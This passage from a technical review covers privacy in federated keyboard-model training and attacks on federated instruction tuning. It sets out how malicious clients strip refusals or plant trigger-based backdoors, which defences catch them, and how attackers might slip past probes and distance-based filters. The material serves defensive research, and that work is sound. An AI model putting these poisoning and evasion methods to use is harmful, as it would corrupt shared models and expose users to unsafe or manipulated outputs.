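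The gap cannot exceed the number of phones divided by the number used per round, so speakers of a language with few users get a weaker guarantee. All the next-word models in this table used the same noise setting and at least 6,500 phones per round.

| Users' country | Estimated phones (millions) | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | Smallest gap in rounds | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |
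| France | 2.79 | 1,280 | 5 | 180 | 0.89 |
| Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 |
| United States, 48-hour timer | 13 | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 |
| United States, 144-hour timer | 13 | 1,360 | 2 | 622 | 0.25 |
| Brazil | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |

The two American models show that ρ depends on more than population size, since a longer timer and half as many rounds cut it by four fifths. Portugal has less room for such changes, because even if its phones took turns perfectly, each would be used again after about 127 rounds.

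Xu and colleagues also tried adaptive clipping, which adjusts the clipping limit during training. Each phone returns one extra bit that shows whether its update was shorter than the current limit, and the server uses a noisy count of these bits to move the limit towards the median length. The privacy proof for the tree requires a constant limit, so a new limit takes effect only when the server starts a new tree. This weakened the guarantee slightly. With adaptive clipping, the German next-word model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. They ended up using adaptive clipping in small trial runs to find a suitable limit, and kept the limit fixed in the final training.

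They trained two of the models, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, with secure aggregation as well, which made training noticeably slower. The server still added the noise, so users had to trust Google to add it.

Later versions made further gains by replacing the fixed tree with a noise pattern optimised for the expected number of rounds and the expected gap between a phone's participations. Xu and Zhang report that this change alone cut ε from 5.37 to 3.42 for the Spanish model in Spain. In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) used the same type of noise for both Portuguese models and roughly doubled the number of phones per round. Brazil's model reached ε = 0.98, but small populations benefited less, and Portugal's model reached only 8.19.

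### Encrypted uploads and published programs

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Google moved the training itself off the phones. The new system relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware-protected areas that run a program on data the machine's operator cannot read. A TEE can also prove which program it is running, through a process called remote attestation. Google uses TEEs made by AMD and Intel.

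Training a model now involves these steps:

1. The phone prepares training text for a particular task.
2. It fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone checks that a public log lists both the service's software and an access policy, which names the programs that may process the data.
3. It encrypts the text, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE that proves it is running a program named in the policy.
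5. That program trains the model round by round inside a group of TEEs, and adds the privacy noise.
6. Only the noisy results leave the TEEs.

The policy contains the complete training program, so outsiders can read how it adds noise. While the program runs, Google can still load some settings or a secret method of preparing each user's data, but the published code shows how the program uses them. In the sample policy that Daly, Xiao and colleagues print, the program stops if ρ would exceed 0.58.

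The key service also prevents the operator from rerunning a round to collect several noisy versions of the same result, since averaging them would cancel some of the noise. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may restart only from the end of one of rounds 200 to 205.

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the server can add the noise once, to the total, and outsiders can check that it does so. The phone's owner then has to trust the hardware and the people who inspect the published code, rather than Google's staff.

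### Wider participation improves privacy too

Another weakness of the old system was that the model was more likely to learn from some people's text than from others'. A phone had to be available when the server was forming a group and stay available until it finished training. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were therefore more likely to take part.

For a Japanese model, Daly, Xiao and colleagues counted 35.5 million phones that were available at some point during 38 days of training under the old system. Only 8.5 million of them, or 24 percent, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never completed it. Under the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model, so interruptions were rarely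 a problem. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

Privacy improves for the same reason. Each Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round, which required 19.5 million contributions. Under the old system, these came from 8.5 million phones, so each phone contributed 2.3 times on average. The new system has 17.8 million uploads, so nobody's data needs to be used more than twice. Because the program has all the uploads before training starts, it can also space the uses of each phone's data as far apart as possible.

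The effect on noise is clearest in an English model. After 5,000 rounds under the old system, one phone could have taken part up to eight times, with gaps as short as 561 rounds. The new system's schedule, based on 11.8 million uploads, let a phone take part at most three times, with gaps of at least 1,822 rounds. To reach ρ = 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier (the noise's standard deviation divided by the clipping limit) of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16.

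Google then tested English models on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each arm. The best model from the new system had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified stayed about the same. With the conversion formula and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell from about 8.3 to about 4.7. Judging by figures Google has published for similar values of ρ, more exact accounting would lower these to roughly 7.5 and 4.1. Leaving δ aside, one phone's data could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 4,100 with the production model and just over 100 with the new one.

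The comparison is imperfect because the production model's ρ is an adjusted figure that assumes the same type of noise as in the new system. The two models also came from separate training runs, one lasting two months and the other three weeks, so the hardware may not explain the whole difference. Still, the participation figures make a large gain plausible.

Wider participation conflicts somewhat with deleting data early, because collection and training must both finish before the decryption keys expire. With 30-day keys, a team that spends six days collecting data has 24 days left to train. Waiting longer to include phones that are rarely available leaves less time for training.

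### Leaks from the hardware

Programs can leak information about their data through side channels, such as how long they run or how much memory they use, even if nobody can read the data directly. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes the design behind Google's system, lists memory access patterns and noise sampling among the possible leaks.

Two years later, Google researchers found that an insider could get around the differential privacy guarantee by combining fake client uploads with observations of message sizes or memory use (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026, *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*). They designed a defence for each of these two channels, using differential privacy to randomise what an observer sees, and had built the one for message sizes. Four other channels, including message timing and memory access patterns,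 remain open research problems. The work deals with statistical queries, so it is unknown how much a training run would leak.

The attestation can also fail. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) showed that whoever controls the host machine can forge the reports meant to prove which software is running, on AMD's first generation of chips with the relevant protection. Daly, Xiao and colleagues do not say which generation of chips Google uses, but they acknowledge known limitations in current TEEs.

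A successful attack would also expose more than before, because the TEEs hold the training text itself. On the old system, an attacker who broke into the server could get updates, or only their sum if secure aggregation was in use.

### Whether this is still federated learning

Training in trusted execution environments (TEEs) is not federated learning by the definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), which requires each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". Google researchers, who were already planning to use TEEs, proposed a replacement in *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024). Under the new definition, a complete federated system gives clients full control over their data, over which programs may use it, and over how well those programs anonymise it, regardless of where the computation takes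 place.

There is a good argument for the change. Unprotected updates can reveal the user's text, so the promise that "the data never leaves the phone" was always weaker than it sounded. A user is arguably better off sending an encrypted upload that only a published program can open than sending a readable update to a server that nobody can inspect.

But "full control" overstates what phone owners have in practice. They can opt out, and their phone can check the policy before it uploads anything. After the upload, they depend on the hardware and on the expiry of the keys, which the key service enforces only on a best-effort basis. Few people will read the training program themselves, so the public log protects them only if somebody else does. The old definition described a simpler protection, since text that never left the phone could not leak from a data centre.

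Daly, Eichner and colleagues also hoped that TEEs would make it possible to train far larger models. They put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million weights, and thought that models with billions of weights would still be too large to train there, even with adapters. So far Google has used the new system only for models of up to 10 million weights, a hundredth the size of the small Llama model that Luo and colleagues trained across universities. Daly, Xiao and colleagues say that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between them. The privacy results therefore apply to keyboard models, and nobody has shown that they hold for a chatbot.

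### Poisoning and accuracy for different users

Google's papers on Gboard say little about poisoning. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) mentions a token that each phone uses to prove its integrity, to keep out networks of hijacked devices. Xu and colleagues note that a misbehaving client cannot weaken the privacy guarantee of well-behaved ones, but this point doesn't cover what such a client could do to the model. Daly, Xiao and colleagues mention poisoning only when describing another system, Intel's OpenFL, which can run TEEs on clients to check how the clients computed their updates.

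Clipping and noise limit the influence of a single phone. In the 2023 models, the standard deviation of the noise was seven times the most that one phone could contribute to a round. But a coordinated group of 65 phones, one percent of a round, could together contribute more than nine times that standard deviation. None of the papers reports a test with such a group.

In the new system, the training program computes the updates, so an attacker can no longer send a crafted update but can still upload invented text. Google's staff cannot inspect the uploads to find it. A program inside the TEE could in principle check for it, but Daly, Xiao and colleagues do not describe one.

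They also give no accuracy figures for different groups of users, and the typing measures in the English test are averages over millions of phones, so a model could serve speakers of a regional dialect badly without visibly changing the averages. The Japanese figures make it likely that the new model has learned from people the old system missed, but Google has not reported whether those people now get better suggestions. Phones that are never on Wi-Fi and charging at the same time still cannot contribute.

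## Malicious clients in federated instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the stage of fine-tuning that teaches a language model to do what users ask. Each training example pairs an instruction with a response. Most pairs show the model how to help, and some how to refuse a harmful request. In federated instruction tuning, the server never sees the pairs, so a malicious client can train on examples that teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

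In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had three of ten clients train on harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. These three clients otherwise followed the protocol. Their examples came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset that labels its unsafe answers, or were written by a language model. The other seven clients trained on real conversations between people and chatbots. All ten started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, so the attackers were suppressing refusals that the model would otherwise have learned from the honest clients during the same run.

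To measure the damage, Ye and colleagues gave the finished model harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, and scored its responses. The Rule score is the percentage of responses that pass a string-matching test. Such tests usually check for stock refusal phrases, so a response that apologises and then complies can pass. The MD-Judge score is the percentage of responses classified as safe by MD-Judge, a language model trained as a safety classifier, which reads the instruction together with the response. MT-Bench measures helpfulness on ordinary questions, using another language model to mark the answers out of ten. Here it covers only the first turn of each conversation.

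When honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and attackers trained on BeaverTails, the model's safety scores fell from 82.9 to 49.8 on Rule and from 66.2 to 26.0 on MD-Judge. Helpfulness barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.14. Of six established defences, including the trimmed mean and Krum (which Multi-Krum extends), the best raised the MD-Judge score only to 27.9.

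### Repairing the model afterwards

Ye and colleagues then had the server repair the model instead of trying to identify the malicious clients. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the combined adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers. Examples from an existing dataset raised the MD-Judge score from 26.0 to 44.2. Examples written by another language model raised it to 84.2, well above the score without any attack. When the damaged model wrote its own examples, with a reminder in the prompt that the harmful questions were dangerous, the score reached 72.9 but helpfulness fell to 3.73.

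The repair only partly restored the Rule score. The best version reached 77.3 and the self-written examples reached 62.7, compared with 82.9 without attackers. The best version also brought the MD-Judge score above 80 with both 50 and 100 clients.

This is extra safety training, and it helps with or without an attack. On WildChat, a second conversation dataset, it raised the MD-Judge score from 43.3 to 74.6 when every client was honest. It suits federated systems because the server needs only the combined model and can run the repair without seeing any single client's update. But Ye and colleagues did not test it on backdoors. A server that doesn't know the trigger cannot write examples containing it, and general refusal training may leave the hidden behaviour in place.

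### From 20 to 50 percent malicious clients

*Safe-FedLLM*, a study from January 2026, repeated the attack on the newer models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and varied the number of attackers. It simulated ten clients with 500 examples each. Honest clients trained on conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and malicious ones trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails or MaliciousGen, a dataset generated by a language model. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, and each trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for ten steps. The table gives the results of plain averaging with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails.

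| Malicious clients | Llama: Rule | Llama: MD-Judge | Llama: MT-Bench | Qwen: Rule | Qwen: MD-Judge | Qwen: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 75.8 | 2.72 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 5.14 |
| 20% | 60.8 | 20.8 | 3.18 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 5.06 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 14.8 | 3.18 | 60.8 | 44.2 | 5.15 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 7.3 | 3.28 | 55.0 | 39.8 | 4.97 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 7.7 | 3.34 | 39.0 | 24.4 | 5.17 |

Two malicious clients out of ten lowered Llama's MD-Judge score from 75.8 to 20.8. Qwen was more resistant, but with 50 percent malicious clients it too gave mostly unsafe answers. The string-matching test is a much more lenient measure of safety than the MD-Judge classifier. At 40 percent malicious clients, it passed 43 percent of Llama's responses, but the classifier can have accepted only a small part of them. Helpfulness didn't fall, and Llama's rose slightly, so an operator who checked only whether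 the model still answered ordinary questions would notice nothing wrong.

### Why distances between adapters say little

When 30 percent of clients were malicious, Multi-Krum raised Llama's Rule score only from 51.7 to 60.2. When the honest clients held WildChat data instead, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging (46.0 against 49.4).

Robust aggregation works by identifying updates that lie far from the rest. Ye and colleagues think this fails because answering a harmful question and answering a harmless one are nearly the same skill. Both kinds of training push the model to reply in detail without refusing, so the adapters change in similar ways. They compared the updates of ten clients, four of them malicious, with two clients on each of five datasets. The updates did not form separate groups by similarity, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

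Honest clients' updates differ because the clients write about different topics. Suppose an adapter had only three numbers, and the first two depended on the topic. Two honest clients send (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), and a malicious one sends (2, 2, −1). The squared distance between the two honest updates is 32, but the squared distance from the malicious update to each of them is only 12, so by distance the malicious update is the most typical of the three. The third number distinguishes it from the honest updates, but a distance weights every number equally, and a real adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3.4 million of them.

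The experiment's design also put these rules at a disadvantage. With three malicious clients among ten, 22 of the 120 possible draws of three clients contain at least two attackers. In those rounds, attackers are the majority, so a rule that relies on the majority favors their updates. With five malicious clients, this happens in half of all rounds. Including all ten clients in every round would test Multi-Krum more fairly.

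### A classifier that reads the adapters

The defence in *Safe-FedLLM* learns beforehand what a malicious update looks like. It uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input. After t local steps the probe takes the change in matrix B, B(t) − B(0), for every adapter in the model's first layer and strings all these numbers together into one long list x. It scales the list to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and computes

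s = σ(a · x/‖x‖ + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is logistic regression. The weights a and the constant c come from training on labelled examples, and s is the estimated probability that the update is malicious. The probe flags an update if s is at least 0.8.

In the three-number example, training might produce a = (0, 0, −10) and c = 0. Both honest updates then get s = 0.08 and the malicious one gets 0.97. Because the probe is trained on labelled updates, it can give zero weight to the numbers that vary with the topic. This also explains how the probe can separate honest from malicious updates even though Ye and colleagues found no groups among them. A difference may be too small to affect overall similarity but consistent enough for a classifier to learn.

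The researchers built three defences on the probe. Each gives every client a trust weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the client's usual weight in the average by it. If the average trust weight in a round falls below 0.2, the server skips the round.

- The step version applies the probe after each of the ten local steps. A client's trust weight is roughly the share of its steps that pass, with recent rounds counting more.
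- The final-update version applies the probe once per round, to the finished update, and averages the results over the rounds in which the client took part.
- The shadow version has each client train a second adapter that never enters the shared model and exists only for the probe to examine. If a share ρ of its steps fail, the trust weight is (1 − ρ)⁷. One failed step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and five cut it to 0.008.

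The next table shows Rule and MD-Judge scores when 30 percent of clients are malicious and hold BeaverTails data. DnC is an earlier defence that looks for outliers along the direction in which the updates vary most.

| Method | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51.7 / 14.8 | 49.4 / 7.9 | 60.8 / 44.2 | 61.4 / 37.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 / 20.6 | 46.0 / 4.4 | 72.9 / 59.0 | 72.9 / 61.0 |
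| DnC | 60.0 / 16.9 | 48.7 / 6.4 | 80.6 / 67.1 | 76.5 / 64.6 |
| Probe, step | 88.9 / 76.4 | 80.6 / 52.5 | 70.4 / 58.5 | 83.7 / 72.1 |
| Probe, final update | 84.4 / 66.0 | 82.1 / 54.8 | 69.0 / 56.7 | 83.9 / 75.8 |
| Probe, shadow | 91.9 / 77.1 | 79.4 / 51.4 | 97.9 / 96.9 | 97.5 / 96.0 |
| No malicious clients | 90.8 / 75.8 | 84.8 / 53.9 | 97.7 / 96.2 | 97.3 / 95.0 |

On Llama, all three versions come close to the result without attackers. On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, the step and final-update versions do slightly worse than Multi-Krum and about ten points worse than DnC. Only the shadow version works well throughout. It also works when five of ten clients are malicious, reaching 94.0 on Rule and 75.4 on MD-Judge for Llama. A defense that relies on an honest majority cannot do this, but the probe can because its criteria for identifying malicious clients come from outside the federation.

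No version can make the model safer than training on the honest data alone would. Llama trained only on honest WildChat conversations still scores 53.9 on MD-Judge, which means the classifier marks almost half of its answers to harmful requests as unsafe. Ye and colleagues' proposed repair could make the model somewhat safer, but nobody has reported using it after a probe.

### What the probe depends on

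The server needs labelled malicious updates before training starts. *Safe-FedLLM* obtained them by simulating a federation in which half the clients were malicious and keeping the updates from the first ten rounds. The simulation used different examples from the main experiment but drew them from the same collections. The good scores therefore show that the probe recognises new examples from the same sources. An attacker with a different aim, or with the same aim and a different style of text, might produce updates unlike any in the probe's training set.

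The probe also requires clients' adapters to start from the same random seed as the adapters it was trained on, and a new base model requires a new probe. Its precision declines even within a single run, because the updates drift as the shared model changes. The step and final-update versions therefore fix every client's trust weight after round 20. A client could behave well for 20 rounds and then attack for the remaining 80 without losing any trust weight. The researchers did not test such a client, or any other attacker who knows about the defence.

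The shadow version doesn't need this freeze, but it relies on clients to train the adapter that the probe examines. A malicious client could train the shadow adapter on harmless text and its real adapter on harmful text, and the probe would pass it every time. In the experiment, the shadow version flagged at least 99 percent of malicious updates and almost no honest ones, but the simulated attackers all trained the shadow adapter as instructed. Trusted hardware on the client could prove that the shadow training ran as prescribed, but clients would need to have that hardware. The shadow adapter also doubled the memory used for training, from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes.

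The two remaining versions, which can work from the client's real update, make more mistakes. With 20 percent malicious clients on LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the final-update version flagged all the attackers but also 13 percent of honest updates. Clients with unusual data may be the most likely to be wrongly flagged. The check is only useful if the server can read each client's adapter, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. The step version needs ten snapshots of the adapter per round instead of one, and the extra snapshots can only make it easier for a server operator to recover the client's text.

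### Backdoors from clients who agree too much

The attacks described so far make a model comply with any harmful request, which a test such as AdvBench will reveal. A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. *FedGraph* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) detects the clients who plant one by how similarly they change the model. Honest clients train on different texts and so change it in different ways, while the attackers all train it to give the same response to the same trigger.

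The server measures the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. It links two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8. For each client it then computes three numbers from this network: how many links the client has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the other clients. The server uses a clustering algorithm to find a group of clients with similar numbers that contains more than half of the federation, and drops all clients outside it.

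In one round of the experiment, the four attackers were all linked to one another and the six honest clients had no links. In another, the honest clients were also all linked to one another, and the server could distinguish the attackers from the honest clients because the attackers' group was smaller.

Chen and colleagues tested ten clients, up to four of which were malicious and had poisoned half of their data. All ten took part in every round. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the attack succeeded in 44 to 92 percent of cases under plain averaging, depending on the trigger. FedGraph reduced this to zero for all five triggers. It caught 95.5 percent of the attackers and wrongly dropped 2.3 percent of the honest clients. Two older filters, FLAME and FreqFed, caught fewer than a quarter of the attackers and dropped about half of the honest clients.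 Both keep the updates that lie close together, which fails when the attackers' updates are more alike than those of the honest clients.

The abstract's claim that FedGraph "consistently reduces attack success rates to below 10%" is too strong. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024" still worked 21 percent of the time on the Llama model. The method also struggles when attackers are few, because it relies on agreement among them. With one malicious client, it caught the attacker only 30 to 40 percent of the time. This mattered little because three of the five triggers had no effect with so few attackers, even under plain averaging. But with three malicious clients using the "Current year: 2024" trigger to produce insults, it caught only 17 percent of them, and the attack succeeded 34 percent of the time, slightly more than with no defence.

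The backdoor results would also be more convincing if they came from working models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a sound model of this size usually scores in the single or low double digits. Chen and colleagues report 353 with FedGraph and more than 100,000 with plain averaging and the older filters. FedGraph did far less damage than the others, but none of these models was fit for use.

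### Backdoors that honest clients carry

Methods of this kind fail when poisoned examples are scattered among honest clients, because every update then carries the backdoor and no clean majority exists. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how this could happen to organisations that collect training text from the public. A malicious user adds poisoned question-and-answer pairs to several collections, and honest clients unknowingly train on them.

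In one experiment, question-answering datasets were divided among 25 clients, and 10 percent of each client's examples were poisoned so that a trigger made the model add an invitation to click a malicious link. On WebQA, with rare tokens as the trigger, the attack succeeded 98 percent of the time under plain averaging and about 97 percent under both Krum and the trimmed mean.

ProtegoFed filters examples, so it has to run where the examples are. It does so once, before training begins.

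1. For each of its examples, a client computes the gradient for one small adapter matrix in the model's last layer. It rewrites the gradient as a mixture of slow and fast waves, a standard technique from signal processing. A backdoor sends many different inputs to a single output, a simple pattern that shows up mainly in the slow waves.
2. The client groups its examples by these features and sends the server the average of its largest group.
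3. The server groups the clients' averages in the same way and sends back the average of the largest group as a reference point.
4. Each client adds the reference point to its own examples, groups them again and trains only on the group that contains it.

ProtegoFed's filtering reduced attack success to zero on all four datasets and with all four types of trigger, including one that was just the question written in the style of the Bible. It found 92 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples but also discarded some clean ones. The published scores imply that, in the hardest case, about a quarter of the discarded examples were clean, but accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. The filtering took 13 seconds, roughly 1 percent of the training time.

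The reference point matters most to clients whose own data are mostly poisoned, because the largest group in their data is the poisoned one. Zhao and colleagues tested a federation in which 60 percent of clients had data that were 70 percent poisoned, half of them by one attacker and half by another. These clients found 11 percent of the poisoned examples when working alone and 99 percent with the reference point. It worked because the clean group, with 40 percent of clients, was larger than either attacker's group, with 30 percent each. If a single attacker had supplied all the poison, the largest group would probably have been the poisoned one.

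FedGraph suits federations where some clients are malicious, provided that attackers control less than half of them. It discards everything a suspect client sends, including what the model could have learned from that client's clean examples. ProtegoFed is better suited to honest clients that may hold poisoned data. It keeps their clean examples but relies on each client to do the filtering, which a malicious client will skip. When Zhao and colleagues made up to 40 percent of clients malicious and had them send misleading averages, the honest clients still found over 99 percent of their own poisoned examples. The server needed a second filter to remove the malicious clients' updates. In both methods, the server has to receive either the whole update or the average of the largest group from each client separately.

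The two studies that examine adapters layer by layer use different layers to detect poisoning. The *Safe-FedLLM* probe uses matrix B from the first layer. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao and colleagues found only 28 percent of the poisoned examples with a first-layer B matrix, but all of them with the last layer. The tasks differ, since the probe evaluates a client's accumulated changes and ProtegoFed evaluates the gradient of one example. Still, a defence tuned on one kind of poisoning may check the wrong layer for another.

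### Harm from honest clients' own text

Poisoning can happen without an attacker, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call unintended data poisoning in *FedDetox*. They point out that people's private text contains angry emails, hateful remarks and discussions of insecure code. A company that trains a model centrally can filter out such material, but a federated server cannot.

Their experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model small enough for phones. Unlike the Llama-2 model in the work of Ye and colleagues, it had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so this test shows whether federated training can erode existing safety training. The clients trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the training loss is

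−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Reducing the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

About 40 percent of the 16,000 prompts were harmful, and the preferred response to each of these complied with the request. After 100 rounds the model complied with 30.8 percent of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 10.8 percent. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 46.9 to 33.9.

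FedDetox puts a filter on each device. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights, is too big for a phone, so Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 25 million weights to imitate it. When the small filter flags a prompt, the client keeps the prompt but marks a standard refusal as the preferred response and its own harmful text as the rejected one, so the example teaches the model to refuse. Compliance with AdvBench fell to 14.0 percent, compared with 25.6 percent when clients deleted the flagged examples instead. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see harmful requests to learn to refuse them, though examples that the filter missed could account for part of the 25.6 percent.

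With the filter, the model refused 5.6 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 7.2 percent for the original model, so the filter did not make it refuse everything. But its TruthfulQA score recovered only to 38.9. On role-playing prompts designed to trick models into complying, every version failed about three quarters of the time or more, and the poisoned model did slightly better than the original.

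Since the filter runs on the device, the server receives no information about the flagged text and secure aggregation can stay in place. Like ProtegoFed, the method relies on honest clients, which is reasonable when the danger is accidental. A larger doubt is that the experiment used no private emails or chats. For much of the harmful data, Zhu and colleagues took a public dataset in which people had tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and swapped the labels so that the worse response counted as the preferred one. Few phones hold text in which two out of five examples reward a harmful answer. The experiment shows that honest clients could do this kind of damage, but no one has yet measured how much ordinary private text would cause.

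## Checking updates that the server may not see

Multi-Krum, FedGraph and the *Safe-FedLLM* probe require the server to read each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents. An operator who wants protection from both a curious server and malicious clients has to check updates that the server cannot read.

### What the masks hide

In the earlier example, clients A, B and C hold 60, −30 and 100, but the server receives the masked numbers 126, 19 and −15 and learns only their total, 130.

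Nothing in these messages shows that the 100 came from C. If A had held the 100 and C the 60, and the pairs' secret numbers had been 1, 25 and 50 instead of 41, 25 and 90, the server would have received the same three messages. Suppose C enters 10,000 instead of 100. The total jumps to 10,030, so the server knows that somebody entered an absurd number, but not who. It can throw away the round, but C can enter 10,000 again in the next one.

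Wang and colleagues point out that secure aggregation yields only sums, so it is incompatible with any rule that needs something else. They mention a partial exception in which a few sums over the same clients can approximate a median. But a malicious client can put any number into those sums too.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, have each client prove that its hidden update stays within a size limit. For every number w in its update, the client sends a commitment

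c = g^w · h^r

Here r is the client's total mask, and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover the exponents from a result. The commitment hides w and prevents the client from later claiming a different value.

When the server multiplies the commitments, their exponents add. The masks in the example are 66 for A, 49 for B and −115 for C, which sum to zero, so the product of the three commitments is g^130. Finding an exponent is feasible when it is known to be small, so the server can recover the total, 130. Each client also sends g^r, which lets the server check that the masks cancel. Ordinary secure aggregation lacks this check, so a client that uses inconsistent masks can change the total by any amount.

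To prove that an update is shorter than a limit B, the client also commits to the square of each number in it and proves that the squares add up to less than B². The client must separately prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic wraps around. On a clock with 100 hours, for example, 10 squared is 100, which counts as 0. Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting B at 1.5 times the median length that clients report, since the median stays reasonable as long as fewer than half of the clients report false lengths.

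The drawback of *RoFL* is that it needs a separate commitment for each number in the update. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) commits to the whole update with a single 256-bit value. To prove that a whole number x lies between 0 and, say, 15, the client proves that it knows three whole numbers whose squares add up to 4x(15 − x) + 1, without revealing them or x. An old result in number theory guarantees that such numbers exist whenever x is in the range. Outside the range the expression is negative, so it cannot be a sum of squares. For example, x = 5 gives 201, which is 14² + 2² + 1², while x = 17 gives −135.

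The two versions respond differently to a failed proof. *ACORN-detect* abandons the round, so one persistent attacker can stall training. *ACORN-robust* identifies the cheating clients and removes their updates, but takes more rounds of messages. With 1,000 clients and 262,144 numbers per update, each client exchanges 1.03 megabytes in *ACORN-detect*. In *ACORN-robust*, each exchanges 1.35 megabytes if the protocol must tolerate 5 percent of clients cheating, and 14 megabytes if it must tolerate a third. Bell and colleagues' privacy proof for *ACORN-robust* assumes that the server follows the protocol.

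### What the proofs cost

Both teams trained the same four small networks with a limit on the length of each update. The table gives time and data as multiples of what secure aggregation uses without any checks.

| Task | Weights | RoFL: time | RoFL: data | ACORN-detect: time | ACORN-detect: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 63 | 36 | 5.5 | 1.05 |
| Photographs, small network | 62,000 | 153 | 37 | 21 | 1.02 |
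| Photographs, larger network | 273,000 | 106 | 36 | 4.8 | 1.01 |
| Shakespeare's text | 818,000 | 6 | 37 | 1.8 | 1.01 |

The time columns are only roughly comparable, because Lycklama and colleagues timed whole rounds and extrapolated the two largest cases, while Bell and colleagues timed the client's part on a laptop. The proofs' added time looks small for the text model mainly because its training is slow. A round took a client 285 seconds without proofs and 520 with them. A recent phone took about three times as long as the laptop to do the cryptography.

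The server also has to verify the clients' proofs. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory verified the proofs of 500 clients in 131 seconds when each update contained 262,144 numbers. It ran out of memory when the updates were twice as long, which checking the proofs in smaller batches would avoid.

*RoFL* can save time with spot checks if the limit applies to each number in the update instead of to the update's length. The client first commits to every number, and the server then picks the ones it wants proofs for. If at least 0.5 percent of the numbers break the limit, checking about 3,700 numbers misses the violation less than once in 100 million tries. For an update of 262,000 numbers, spot checks cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. But an attacker who hides a single enormous number would escape the check almost 99 percent of the time. Bell and colleagues reject spot checks in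 a similar system because one or a few huge numbers can be enough to corrupt a model. I would call this a serious flaw if spot checks were not optional.

### Small updates that do harm

A valid proof shows that an update is within the limit, but not what data the client used or whether it trained at all. In the three-number example from the previous section, the honest updates (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1) have a length of 4.1 and the malicious update (2, 2, −1) has a length of 3, so any limit that accepts the honest updates also accepts the malicious one.

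Lycklama and colleagues tested which attacks a limit on update size stops. They trained image classifiers in which one of the 30 or 40 clients in a round was malicious. Without a limit, that client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. With a limit, this attack failed. A malicious client that took part in every round also failed when it targeted common inputs, such as by trying to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones. Its success rate stayed below 10 percent because the honest clients kept correcting the model.

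The limit was less effective for rare inputs. The attack succeeded half the time after 75 rounds on sevens written in the European style, and after 500 rounds on photographs of one airline's planes, which the attacker wanted the model to label as trucks. Few honest clients had such examples, so their updates did little to counteract the attack. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones. A nonsense trigger word in a prompt probably works the same way, although these experiments did not include language models.

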